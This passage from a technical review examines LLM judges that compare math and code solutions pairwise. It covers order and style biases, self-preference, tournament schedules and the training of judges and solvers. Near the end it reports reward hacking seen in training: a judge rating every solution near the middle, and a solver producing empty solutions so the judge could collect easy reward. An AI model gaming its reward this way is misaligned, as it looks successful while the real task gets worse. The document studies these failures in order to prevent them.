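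When several criteria vote on a match, random tie-breaks can outvote a stable verdict. Suppose one of five criteria names the same winner in both orders, and the other four get random votes. That solution then wins only 11 times in 16, but it would always win if the other four abstained. Guan and Du describe random votes in their main text but say in an appendix that they discard judgments that depend on the order, so it isn't clear which rule produced their results.

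If the judge can call a tie, the program also needs a rule for when the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, accept that winner. They record a tie when the judge picks opposite winners in the two orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts both cases as disagreements but reports them separately, which is useful because a full reversal is a stronger sign that the judge is unreliable.

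Labeling each solution separately shows more precisely which solution's verdict is in doubt. If the judge passes solution A in both orders but solution B in only one, only B needs another check.

### Order effects in current models

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested recent models on pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. One plan came from a published paper, and the other was the same plan with a planted flaw. The median plan had about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2 percent of a plan's words. The models judged each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder plan.

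Claude Opus 5 picked the correct solution in both orders for 77.9 percent of the 1,858 pairs, and its average accuracy in a single order was between 86 and 88 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders for about 43 percent of pairs, and its single-order average was about 66 percent. The gap between the two scores is half the share of pairs that a judge gets right in only one order, so that share is about 46 percent for Opus 4.6 and 16 to 20 percent for Opus 5, close to the 18 percent in the worked example.

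These shares are probably higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. They also mostly called each judge only once per order, so some of the disagreement may be random variation. But order clearly had an effect, because when a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order that put the sound plan first.

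Ebadian and colleagues also examined the pairs that a judge got right in only one order. A separate model compared the judge's explanation for the right verdict with a description of the planted flaw. Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92.0 percent of these cases and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 75.7 percent, which supports taking another look at pairs whose verdict changes with the order.

This suggests giving a third call both explanations and asking it to settle the point where they conflict. In mathematics, that point is often a step the judge can recompute. Nobody has tested this here, and the audit didn't examine how convincing the explanations for the wrong verdicts were.

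Order can also affect a judge that gives the right verdict in both orders. Several models, the Opus models most clearly, were less confident and reasoned for longer when the sound plan came second. If ratings or stated probabilities will determine how much a comparison counts, averaging them over both orders is safer.

Training can address position bias. The survey describes methods that reward a judge for reaching the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict whichever solution comes first. Rewarding consistency alone would be a poor approach, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

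### Length, formatting and confident wording

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to measure other irrelevant influences. They started from general requests, each with two replies and a human preference between them. To test features of style, they had a language model rewrite each pair so that the worse reply gained the feature and the better reply lost it. Another model then checked that the better reply was still better. In one example, the right reply states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one claims the opposite "after detailed examination of the decimal values".

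The table gives the flip rate for three features. The flip rate is the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The last two columns count all verdicts that flipped in each direction, across every bias the benchmark tests for that type of judge.

| Judge | Output | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
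| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 1,087 | 118 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 766 | 303 |
| o4-mini | Text | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 476 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 444 | 222 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 384 | 291 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Score | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 288 | 243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Score | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 588 | 161 |

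Length and formatting distorted the verdicts of every judge in the table more than confident wording did. Zhou and colleagues found that models with strong reasoning were less susceptible, but those models differ from the others in many ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The flip rate also includes verdicts that would have changed for no particular reason, and the last two columns help separate these from bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 right verdicts and gained 118, so its accuracy fell by 21.5 percentage points over 4,504 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 and gained 291, a net drop of 2.1 points.

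The benchmark also tests for position bias, with flip rates from 7.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 52.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test starts with the better reply in first place and then moves it to second, so it can detect bias toward the first position but would miss bias toward the second.

These were general requests. A change of style may sway a math judge less because the judge can recompute the answer, but it may also be less confident on hard problems. The benchmark doesn't test either possibility.

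It also doesn't show whether comparison makes judges more or less sensitive to length and polish, since no judge assessed the same replies both alone and in pairs. Comparison could make them less sensitive by drawing attention to the step where the two solutions disagree, rather than to style. But it could also make a short, correct solution look thin, as in the Django example, where pairwise judging chose the longer patch.

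An explicit criterion can change a judge's preference for length. Guan and Du added conciseness as a sixth criterion in their tournament and weighted it three times as heavily as each of the others. The selected solutions became 13 to 16 percent shorter on AIME and 8 to 14 percent shorter on HMMT. Accuracy fell by at most three problems in any setting. By the same logic, a criterion such as "better explained" may favor longer solutions.

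Another option is to rewrite both solutions in one format before judging them. To avoid changing the mathematics, *RealMath-Eval* gives the rewriting model the solution without the problem and forbids it to correct errors or to add or remove steps. Rewriting did little to improve the poor grading of student answers in that study, but the graders saw one answer at a time. When a judge compares two solutions, a common format would also remove differences in presentation between them.

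Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found that persuasive wording raised judges' scores for wrong math solutions and helped solutions win when judges compared two of them. Telling the judges to ignore the wording did not reliably correct this.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also matter. The survey cites an experiment with math problems that asked for a comparison. Logically equivalent questions got different answers depending on whether they contained "more", "less" or "equal", and the answers leaned toward the word in the question. The experiment tested solvers, not judges, but it is a reason to ask a judge for a label for each solution, which doesn't suggest an answer, rather than whether A is more convincing than B.

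### Showing the solver's chain of reasoning

A judge needs to see a solution's steps to check them, but seeing them can also make it trust the solution more than it should. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had judges assess answers from Qwen3-8B, either alone or with the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Each judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing out any checks or explanation.

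The clearest test in mathematics used 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to MATH-500 problems. The table shows how many of each the judges misjudged.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
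| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 | 2 | 15 |

The reasoning made the two Qwen models accept nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more answers, both right and wrong, so its total number of mistakes hardly changed. Only Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate overall, mainly because it rejected fewer right answers.

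Strong judges did better on factual questions. Only 23.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from the Natural Questions dataset were right. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers, it accepted 57.8 percent without seeing the reasoning and 88.0 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0 to 18.8 percent when it saw the reasoning, and its verdicts became more accurate. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including Claude, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

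Tu and colleagues also used factual questions to test how much a smooth argument matters. They added four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of a year, to the reasoning without changing the answers. GPT-4o accepted 48.6 percent of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4 percent with the statements at the start, and 39.2 percent with them at the end. They didn't run this test on mathematics.

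All these judges assessed one answer at a time. In a pair where both solutions show similar reasoning, the extra trust may partly cancel out. It can't if one solution comes with pages of reasoning and the other is a short final write-up, so both should appear in the same form. Having the judge write its own checks before the verdict is also sensible, but this experiment didn't allow that, so it doesn't measure the benefit.

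### Preference for the judge's own style

A judge may also favor solutions that read like its own. Chen and colleagues had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders to counter position bias. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution 86 percent of the time when that solution was wrong and the other was right.

Yet in pairs with exactly one right solution, the model was correct nearly 97 percent of the time when it chose its own. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong when the other model was right. Suppose its own solution is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs. If it chooses its own solution in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, it chooses 85 percent of its own wrong solutions, but 96.6 percent of the solutions of its own that it chooses are right. Several of the other models were small, so its own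 solution would be wrong in a larger share of such pairs against equally strong models.

The 86 percent may reflect the judge repeating its own mathematical error as well as a preference for style. To separate the two, a third model could rewrite both solutions in one style. If the preference then disappears, style was the cause, but if it remains, a shared error is more likely.

Familiarity could explain a real preference for certain styles. A language model tends to assign higher probability to text that resembles its own, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that link this probability to biased judging. It therefore records the probability each judge assigns to each response and checks how much this probability explains the judge's preference for its own model family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also examines style, but on open-ended tasks.

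Only some judges favor responses from their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted statistically for other influences on the scores and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to do so, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower. On university-level proofs, QEDBENCH found almost no family preference.

In ordinary best-of-N, one model writes all the candidates, so any preference the judge has for that model's style applies to both solutions in a pair and largely cancels out. The same is true when solutions are graded individually and then ranked. The preference matters more when the candidates come from different models and one of those models is also the judge. A comparison can then put the judge's own style against an unfamiliar one, and a small preference can decide a close match.

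Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced judges' preference for their own wrong solutions. Using a judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of this problem and also helps against shared errors.

### Reward models that return only a score

A reward model that scores each solution separately has no position bias, but style can still change its scores. By 2024, researchers were testing the robustness of reward models with benchmarks such as RewardMATH for math solutions and RM-Bench for a wider range of tasks.

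JudgeBiasBench shows that reward models now differ widely in how much biases affect their verdicts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0 and 83.1 percent. Across all the biases, however, 11.4 percent of the Skywork model's correct verdicts flipped, compared with 23.3 percent of the other model's. The Skywork model's flips went in both directions almost equally often, so much of its 11.4 percent may be noise. High accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't show that a reward model ignores style.

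The rewriting affected the scores even where the ranking stayed the same. The better reply's average lead fell by 7 percent for the Skywork model, from 9.15 to 8.54, and by 36 percent for the other model, from 1.44 to 0.92. In reinforcement learning, a reward that rises with length or polish can teach a model to write longer or more polished solutions without making them more correct.

An older Skywork reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a flip rate of 20.6 percent, nearly twice that of the V2 model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the V2 models' robustness to larger and cleaner sets of human preferences.

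They also tested a training method meant to reduce bias. For each request, they added wrong replies with an irrelevant feature, such as length or confident wording, and trained the judge to prefer the better reply. The table shows results, in percent, for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. Each pair of rows compares the same training procedure with and without the added replies.

| Judge and training data | Flip rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
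|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts, ordinary data | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Written verdicts, added replies | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Scores only, ordinary data | 30.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| Scores only, added replies | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

The flip rates fell by about half or more, the largest measured effect of any style remedy described here. But both trained judges were about 5 points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, whereas a judge that ignored style should do about equally well on both.

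A likely explanation is that the judges learned to penalize these features. In the added training examples, the long or confident reply was always the worse one, and the style tests in JudgeBiasBench have the same pattern, so a judge that always preferred the plainer reply would do very well on those tests. Such a judge could reject a correct math solution for being long and well formatted, so the tests also need pairs in which the correct solution is the longer, better formatted one.

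## Using verdicts to choose a solution or train a model

A verdict covers only two solutions. To choose among eight or sixty-four, a program also needs a rule for which solutions to compare and how to combine the results. To train a model, it needs a way to turn verdicts into examples or rewards.

### PairJudge RM's knockout, step by step

The knockout that Liu and colleagues use starts by grouping the candidate solutions by final answer. Each round then works as follows:

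1. The program pairs solutions from different groups, so two solutions with the same answer never meet.
2. The judge labels both solutions in each pair. If it passes only one, that one advances.
3. If it passes both, the program picks one at random.
4. If it passes neither, both are out.

The rounds continue until one solution remains or all the remaining ones give the same answer.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the hexagon problem. Three answer 42, three answer 126, one answers 84 and one answers 21. The program pairs 42 with 126 twice, 42 with 84, and 126 with 21. In the first two matches, the judge passes only the 42. In the third, it wrongly passes both solutions, and the program picks 84 at random. In the fourth, it rejects both. Two solutions with 42 and one with 84 remain. In the next round, 84 loses to one of the 42s, and the other 42 has no opponent. Both remaining solutions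 answer 42, so the tournament ends after five comparisons, compared with seven for a plain knockout of eight solutions.

Liu and colleagues don't say what to return if the judge rejects every candidate. This can happen in the last match, for example if the judge rejects both 42 and 84. The program could then return the most common answer among all the original candidates. If a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, it should instead return nothing and pass the problem to a person, since an empty pool may mean that every candidate is wrong.

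The pairing rule favors common answers. Read literally, the published algorithm keeps a solution in the pool when it has no opponent. If one solution correctly answers 42 and the other seven all answer 126, the correct solution has to beat all seven. With a judge that is right 85 percent of the time, its chance of doing so is 0.85⁷ = 32 percent. If the seven wrong answers all differ, it needs at most three wins, and its chance is 0.85³ = 61 percent. A mistake that many candidates share therefore hurts here as it does in majority voting, though majority voting would never choose a lone correct solution over seven that share a wrong answer.

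### How often a lone correct solution wins

An accuracy of 85 percent per match is realistic. It lies within the range of 83 to 90 percent that *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* reports for matches between a right and a wrong solution in mathematics. With eight candidates and one correct solution, that solution has to win three matches:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61

A judge that is right in 17 matches out of 20 thus loses the correct solution nearly two times in five. Taking the majority of three independent judgments per match raises the accuracy of each match:

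0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

The chance of winning the whole tournament rises to 0.94³ = 0.83. The number of judgments rises from 7 to at most 21, and the program can skip the third judgment whenever the first two agree.

The figure of 0.61 assumes that a wrong solution advances from every match without the correct one, which must happen if the judge always names a winner. PairJudge RM gives each solution its own label, so it can eliminate both. If it did so in every match between two wrong solutions, the correct one would have no opponents after the first round, and its chance of being chosen would rise to 0.85.

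More candidates help if they include more correct solutions. On MATH-500, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the solutions, PairJudge RM's accuracy rose from 61.0 percent with 16 candidates to 64.6 with 32 and 65.6 with 64. Majority voting rose from 57.0 to 58.8 and stayed there. ArmoRM, one of the reward models compared, fell from 51.6 to 49.8. A larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that a selector can mistake for correct ones, and for ArmoRM this seems to have outweighed the benefit.

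### Why repeated judgments are not independent

A judge's output is partly random, so it can give different verdicts on the same pair. But repeated calls use the same model, prompt and solutions, so a judge that tends to overlook the word "each" in the streaming problem will make the same mistake in most of its votes. Its accuracy therefore varies from pair to pair, and the effect of voting depends on how it varies. The table shows three invented judges, all with an average accuracy of 85 percent.

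| How the judge reaches 85 percent | One judgment | Majority of three | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 85 percent of the time on every pair | 85 | 94 | 100 |
| Right 95 percent of the time on four fifths of pairs and 45 percent on the rest | 85 | 88 | 80 |
| Always right on 85 percent of pairs and always wrong on the rest | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The judge in the middle row is wrong more often than right on the hard fifth of the pairs. Voting makes a judge more consistent, so with very many votes this one gets every hard pair wrong. A few votes still help overall because they remove occasional mistakes on the easier pairs.

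In experiments, repeated votes raised accuracy much less than independent votes would. Guan and Du ran their tournament with a generic question, asked either once or five times per match. For GPT-5.2's solutions, the extra votes raised accuracy from 66.67 to 69.33 percent on AIME and from 27.96 to 31.18 percent on HMMT. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, the gains were 0.66 and 2.15 percentage points. Each gain amounts to between one and four problems and required five times as many calls.

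*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad and passed seven, although all 48 contained critical errors. It still passed flawed proofs when the researchers took the majority of five judgments or showed it a correct solution.

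Votes on different criteria, or from judges in different model families, should share fewer errors, but adding judges doesn't always help. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of several judges to select proofs, the average generally did no better than the best single judge.

Matches in different rounds aren't independent either, which can help the correct solution. Suppose a judge always picks 85 percent of correct solutions over any incorrect opponent and never picks the other 15 percent. A lone correct solution then has an 85 percent chance of winning all three matches, not the 61 percent that independent matches would give (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Multiplying the accuracies shows how errors can add up, but it doesn't predict the result of a real tournament.

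### When a knockout is guaranteed to work

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout can become as reliable as one likes on a given problem if two conditions hold. The solver must have some chance g of writing a correct solution. And for every possible pair of a right and a wrong solution, the judge must pick the right one with a probability of at least q, where q is above one half. With N candidates and K independent judgments per match, they show that

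P(failure) ≤ (1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(q − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second bounds the chance that a correct candidate loses in one of the ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds. If one solution in eight is correct and q is 0.85, then 64 candidates and 32 judgments per match keep the failure rate below 0.3 percent. That takes 63 × 32 = 2,016 judgments. For 8 candidates and 3 judgments per match, the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

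Adding candidates also works when the number of judgments per match stays fixed. If p is the share of correct solutions in one round, a place in the next round goes to a correct solution when both entrants are correct, or when one is and it wins:

p(next) = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If each candidate has a one in eight chance of being correct and q is 0.85, the winner is correct 47 percent of the time with 8 candidates, 64 percent with 16, 80 percent with 32 and 91 percent with 64. The figure for 8 candidates is lower than the 61 percent above because eight random solutions include no correct one about a third of the time.

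The condition on q requires the judge to do better than chance on every pair of a right and a wrong solution to the problem, so an average of 85 percent isn't enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and show how it limits real tournaments. They tested knockouts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as both solver and judge. Accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent with 64 candidates. They then picked the problems on which some but not all solutions were correct and the judge seemed to do better than chance. In new trials on these problems, accuracy rose from 55 to 80 percent before leveling off.

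They also propose a league, in which each solution meets several random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate wins. A league can still choose a correct solution when the judge consistently gets one pairing wrong. If the correct solution beats six opponents but always loses to a seventh, a knockout eliminates it whenever those two meet, while a league gives it a win rate of 86 percent. The league's guarantee requires some correct solution to have a higher average win rate than every wrong one. This condition can fail if the judge prefers a wrong solution to most of its opponents.

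Leagues and knockouts performed about equally well on GPQA. With 16 candidates, comparing each with four or five others was enough to match the accuracy of comparing all pairs.

### Which pairs to compare

The number of comparisons depends on the schedule. The figures in the table are for one judgment per pair in one order, so judging each pair in both orders doubles them.

| Method | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
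|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 192 |
| V1 at three comparisons per candidate | 24 | 48 | 192 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

A Swiss system, which many chess tournaments use, eliminates no solutions. Each round pairs solutions with similar records, so a solution that loses because of one bad verdict misses a point but stays in the tournament. Comparing all pairs reduces the effect of a single bad verdict the most. Suppose only one of eight solutions is correct, and the judge picks it over a wrong one 85 percent of the time and chooses at random between two wrong ones. Comparing all pairs then finds the correct solution a little over 75 percent of the time, against 61 percent for a knockout. All the comparisons can also run at once, while each round of a knockout can start only after the previous one finishes.

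Singh and colleagues' V1 is a Swiss system that weights each comparison by the gap between the judge's two ratings. It computes a score μ for each solution i from its comparisons with opponents j:

μᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and w is the weight, normally a ninth of the rating gap. The paper lists the values of v in the opposite order, but μ is a win rate only if they are read this way. Suppose a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 2 and loses to another by 5 to 6. The weights are 7/9 and 1/9, so μ is 0.875, compared with 0.5 if the weights were equal.

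When there are few comparisons, an easy opponent can inflate μ, because the formula counts a large win over a weak solution more than a narrow win over a strong one. V1's choice of pairs reduces this problem. The program starts with random pairs so that every solution takes part. It then gives more comparisons to solutions that have had too few, against opponents with similar scores. It uses the remaining comparisons on solutions that are close together in the ranking, where the order is most doubtful, and prefers pairs that the judge hasn't seen. Solutions that have lost badly therefore get few further comparisons.

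Choosing pairs this way worked better than choosing them at random. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3 percent with V1's pairs and 72.5 percent with random pairs, a difference of five problems. Both methods used 48 comparisons per problem. Selecting a solution helped most on the benchmark's hard problems, where a single attempt succeeded 40.2 percent of the time and V1's choice succeeded 63.9 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues didn't report the comparison with random pairs for mathematics.

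Guan and Du compared four schedules, but only on chess. In one task, the model had to complete the last move of a game with a legal destination square, and GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each of 300 problems. A single knockout chose a correct answer for 70.0 percent of the problems, a Swiss system for 70.3 percent, double elimination (where a solution is out after two losses) for 72.3 percent, and comparing all pairs for 75.7 percent. A perfect selector would have reached 80 percent. Comparing all pairs therefore got 17 more problems right than the single knockout, over half of the 30 that a perfect selector would have added, although Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of what the comparisons can offer. Comparing all pairs took four times as much compute as the knockout, which may be worthwhile for eight candidates, but the extra compute isn't worthwhile for sixty-four.

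The result of a knockout also depends on which solutions are paired. Guan and Du drew five random brackets per problem and recomputed the results. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their method and of judging single solutions against the same criteria.

| Solutions and problems | Average of five brackets | Lowest to highest | Single solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 82.68 | 80.67 to 84.00 | 78.00 |
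| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 38.06 | 36.56 to 40.86 | 36.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 98.13 | 97.33 to 99.33 | 96.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 55.26 | 53.76 to 58.06 | 50.54 |

The paper describes the effect of the bracket as small, which is mostly true on AIME. For GPT-5.2 on HMMT, however, the scores from the best and worst brackets differ by four problems. The main result there, 39.78 percent, came from a better-than-average bracket and is 3.2 points above single judging. Averaged over all five brackets, the lead is 1.5 points.

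**Circular preferences.** If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the winner of any tournament among them depends only on the schedule. Guan and Du found that 89 to 98 percent of triples were free of such circles, depending on the criterion and the judge. A judge that picked winners by flipping coins would avoid a circle in 75 percent of triples. A judge whose preferences are never circular can still pick the wrong solution.

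### Comparing many at once and mixing methods

Toshniwal and colleagues shorten the tournament by putting more solutions into each comparison. In their GenSelect prompt, they show a reasoning model up to 16 solutions and ask for the number of the best one. With 64 candidates, four comparisons of 16 solutions each produce four winners, and a fifth comparison decides among them. A pairwise knockout takes 63 comparisons in six rounds. Each GenSelect prompt is longer, but the judge reads 68 solutions in total instead of 126.

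The number of solutions compared at once made almost no difference to accuracy. QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 AIME and HMMT problems and then judged them. It chose a correct solution for 72.1 percent of the problems when comparing 2 at a time, 72.6 percent with 4, 72.3 percent with 8, and 72.1 percent with 16. Majority voting reached 68.4 percent, and grading solutions one at a time reached 69.1 percent. Running the selection eight times and voting on the results added only 0.4 to 1.3 points, another sign that repeated judgments share errors.

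These results weaken the case for comparing solutions in pairs specifically. The benefit seems to come from showing the judge competing solutions side by side, and a capable reasoning model can compare more than two. The model's context window limits how many fit; for QwQ-32B it was about 41,000 tokens for prompt and reply together. Larger comparisons also lose detail, because a judge that picks one solution out of 16 does not return a verdict on each of the others. GenSelect works from summaries of the solutions, which suits choosing an answer better than checking every step.

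Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether it would work better to replace the selection calls with calls that generate more solutions. With DeepSeek-R1, a majority vote over 32 solutions gave 84.4 percent accuracy, while 16 solutions and 16 selection calls gave 87.1. With eight calls in total, voting was slightly ahead, 82.8 to 82.4. For the weaker QwQ-32B, selection did better at every total they tried.

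For proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues combine a knockout with single grading. The knockout cuts a large pool down to a short list. The judge then grades each remaining proof many times on its own, and the highest average wins. In one experiment they started from 256 proofs, reduced them to 16 and graded each of those 32 times. The cost can be worked out from the design:

- Knockout, then grading: 240 comparisons and 512 grades, 752 calls in all.
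- Grading all 256 proofs 32 times: 8,192 calls.
- Comparing all pairs: 32,640 calls.

Most of the proofs in the pool are easy to discard, so the knockout can eliminate each one with a single comparison. Mistakes matter more near the end, where averaging repeated grades reduces random error. The average grade also gives some idea of whether the winner is good, which a win over a bad proof doesn't.

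The evidence for the combination is encouraging, but there is little of it for proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues ran this large version on a single olympiad problem, where it chose a correct proof half the time and their plain selection method never did. On problems with final answers, the combination did at least as well as either method alone, and GPT-OSS-120B got every AIME 2025 problem right in all eight runs. They also compared all-pairs selection with averaged single grades on two sets of proofs, and neither method was consistently better. One of those sets has only 29 problems, so a difference of one problem changes the score by 3.4 percentage points.

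### Training a judge on filtered verdicts

Liu and colleagues trained PairJudge RM on verdicts from a larger model. They filtered 860,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, down to 426,000, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 24 solutions to each. To save money, they set aside problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge a knockout tournament for each of the remaining 343,000. Because the training pairs came from tournaments rather than random selection, they resembled the pairs PairJudge RM would later compare.

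The tournaments produced 2.2 million comparisons, an average of 6.4 per problem. An ordinary knockout of 24 solutions takes 23 comparisons, so shared answers and double eliminations must have ended many of the tournaments early. Gemini labeled both solutions correctly in 1.3 million comparisons, or 59 percent. The format filter left 432,000 of these, published as PairJudge-432K. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce these judgments, including the written checks.

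A label can be correct even when the checks behind it are wrong. Suppose Gemini rejects the answer 126 on the grounds that 21 × 6 is 120. If the label is right and the check has the required form, the example goes into the data set despite the false multiplication, and the smaller model learns to write checks with errors like this one.

Many of the labels that pass the filter could be correct by luck. The two solutions in a pair always have different answers, so the labels can mark the first as right, the second as right, or neither, and a random guess among the three is correct one time in three. If Gemini had judged soundly in 850,000 comparisons and guessed in the other 1.35 million, it would also have produced 1.3 million correct pairs of labels, 450,000 of them by luck. A real judge doesn't guess like this, and nobody has measured the true share of lucky labels.

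A program can make the filter stricter by recomputing the arithmetic in the checks and discarding examples with errors. To verify the logic, someone has to read a sample, or a second judge has to assess the checks.

The filter also shifted the data toward easy pairs. It removed comparisons that Gemini judged incorrectly, so PairJudge RM's training data included few of the pairs that were difficult for Gemini, its teacher.

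### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

A judge can learn by writing its own judgments and receiving a reward for each correct verdict, instead of copying another model's judgments. The judge is then no longer limited by the other model's ability, but it can still be rewarded for reaching a correct verdict by luck, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

The Reward Reasoning Model (2025) is one judge trained in this way. Guan and Du describe using its pairwise verdicts either to run a knockout tournament or to compute Elo ratings (the system used to rank chess players) from all pairs.

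Mahdavi and colleagues show what such training can and can't improve, though their judge grades one proof at a time instead of comparing two. They trained Qwen3-30B on proofs with human labels and rewarded it when its verdict matched the label. They then tested it on other proofs and on solutions to hard problems with known answers, where half the solutions had the right answer. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that were good, and recall is the share of good solutions that the judge accepted. All figures are percentages.

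| Judge | Proofs, precision | Proofs, recall | Final answers, precision | Final answers, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced prompt, before training | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Balanced prompt, after training | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Strict prompt, before training | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |

The training more than doubled the judge's precision on proofs. But on problems with final answers, more than a third of the solutions it accepted still had the wrong answer, about the same share as before. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to spot the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, more than it learned to follow the mathematics.

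The drop in recall may not be a fault, because a judge trained on proofs may reject a right answer with a thin derivation. The precision is harder to explain this way, since a wrong answer always means that a step is invalid. The last row supports their suspicion, since a stricter prompt gave much the same results without any training.

Singh and colleagues call their joint training of solver and judge V1-PairRL. For each problem the model writes several solutions, a program tests them, and the model then rates pairs of them. The reward for a judgment is

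r = ½ × the sum over both solutions of (1 − |v − y|), counting only those with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

Here v is the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is the true value, 1 or 0. If the model rates a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, it earns 0.9. If it rates the wrong one 0.4 instead, that rating earns nothing and the total falls to 0.45.

They describe two ways in which the training collapsed without safeguards:

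- **The safe bet.** Without the limit of 0.2, the judge learned to rate every solution near the middle, which avoids large errors and distinguishes nothing.
- **The empty solution.** When the training included pairs of two wrong solutions, the model could start writing empty or trivially wrong ones. These are easy to rate, so the judging half earned its reward while the solving half got worse. Singh and colleagues now use only pairs with at least one correct solution.

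Without the limit, a rating of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5. If a judge assigns a solution a 55 percent chance of being correct, rating it 1 would earn only slightly more on average, 0.55, and would earn nothing if the solution is wrong. With the limit, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing, so the judge has a strong incentive to commit to a high or low rating.

The results come from code, where a program can test every solution. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model reached 53.9 percent when it chose among 16 of its own solutions by comparing them in pairs. A model trained the same way to rate single solutions reached 47.4 percent. Learning to judge also seemed to help the model solve problems. On a single attempt, V1-PairRL beat ordinary training by 2.7 to 8.7 points on three benchmarks, with the same number of outputs per problem. A version that learned to judge from a fixed set of old solutions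 did worse, which supports training the two skills together. Singh and colleagues didn't train on mathematics, where comparing final answers could replace the tests.

### Training a solver on pairwise verdicts

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou and colleagues reward a solver with a judge's verdicts, but only where a program can't tell its solutions apart.

Their starting point is a common training method that samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

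advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a program scores a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. When all eight solutions in a group are right, their average score is 1 and every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero when all eight are wrong. The solver learns nothing from these groups, so the computation used to write them is wasted.

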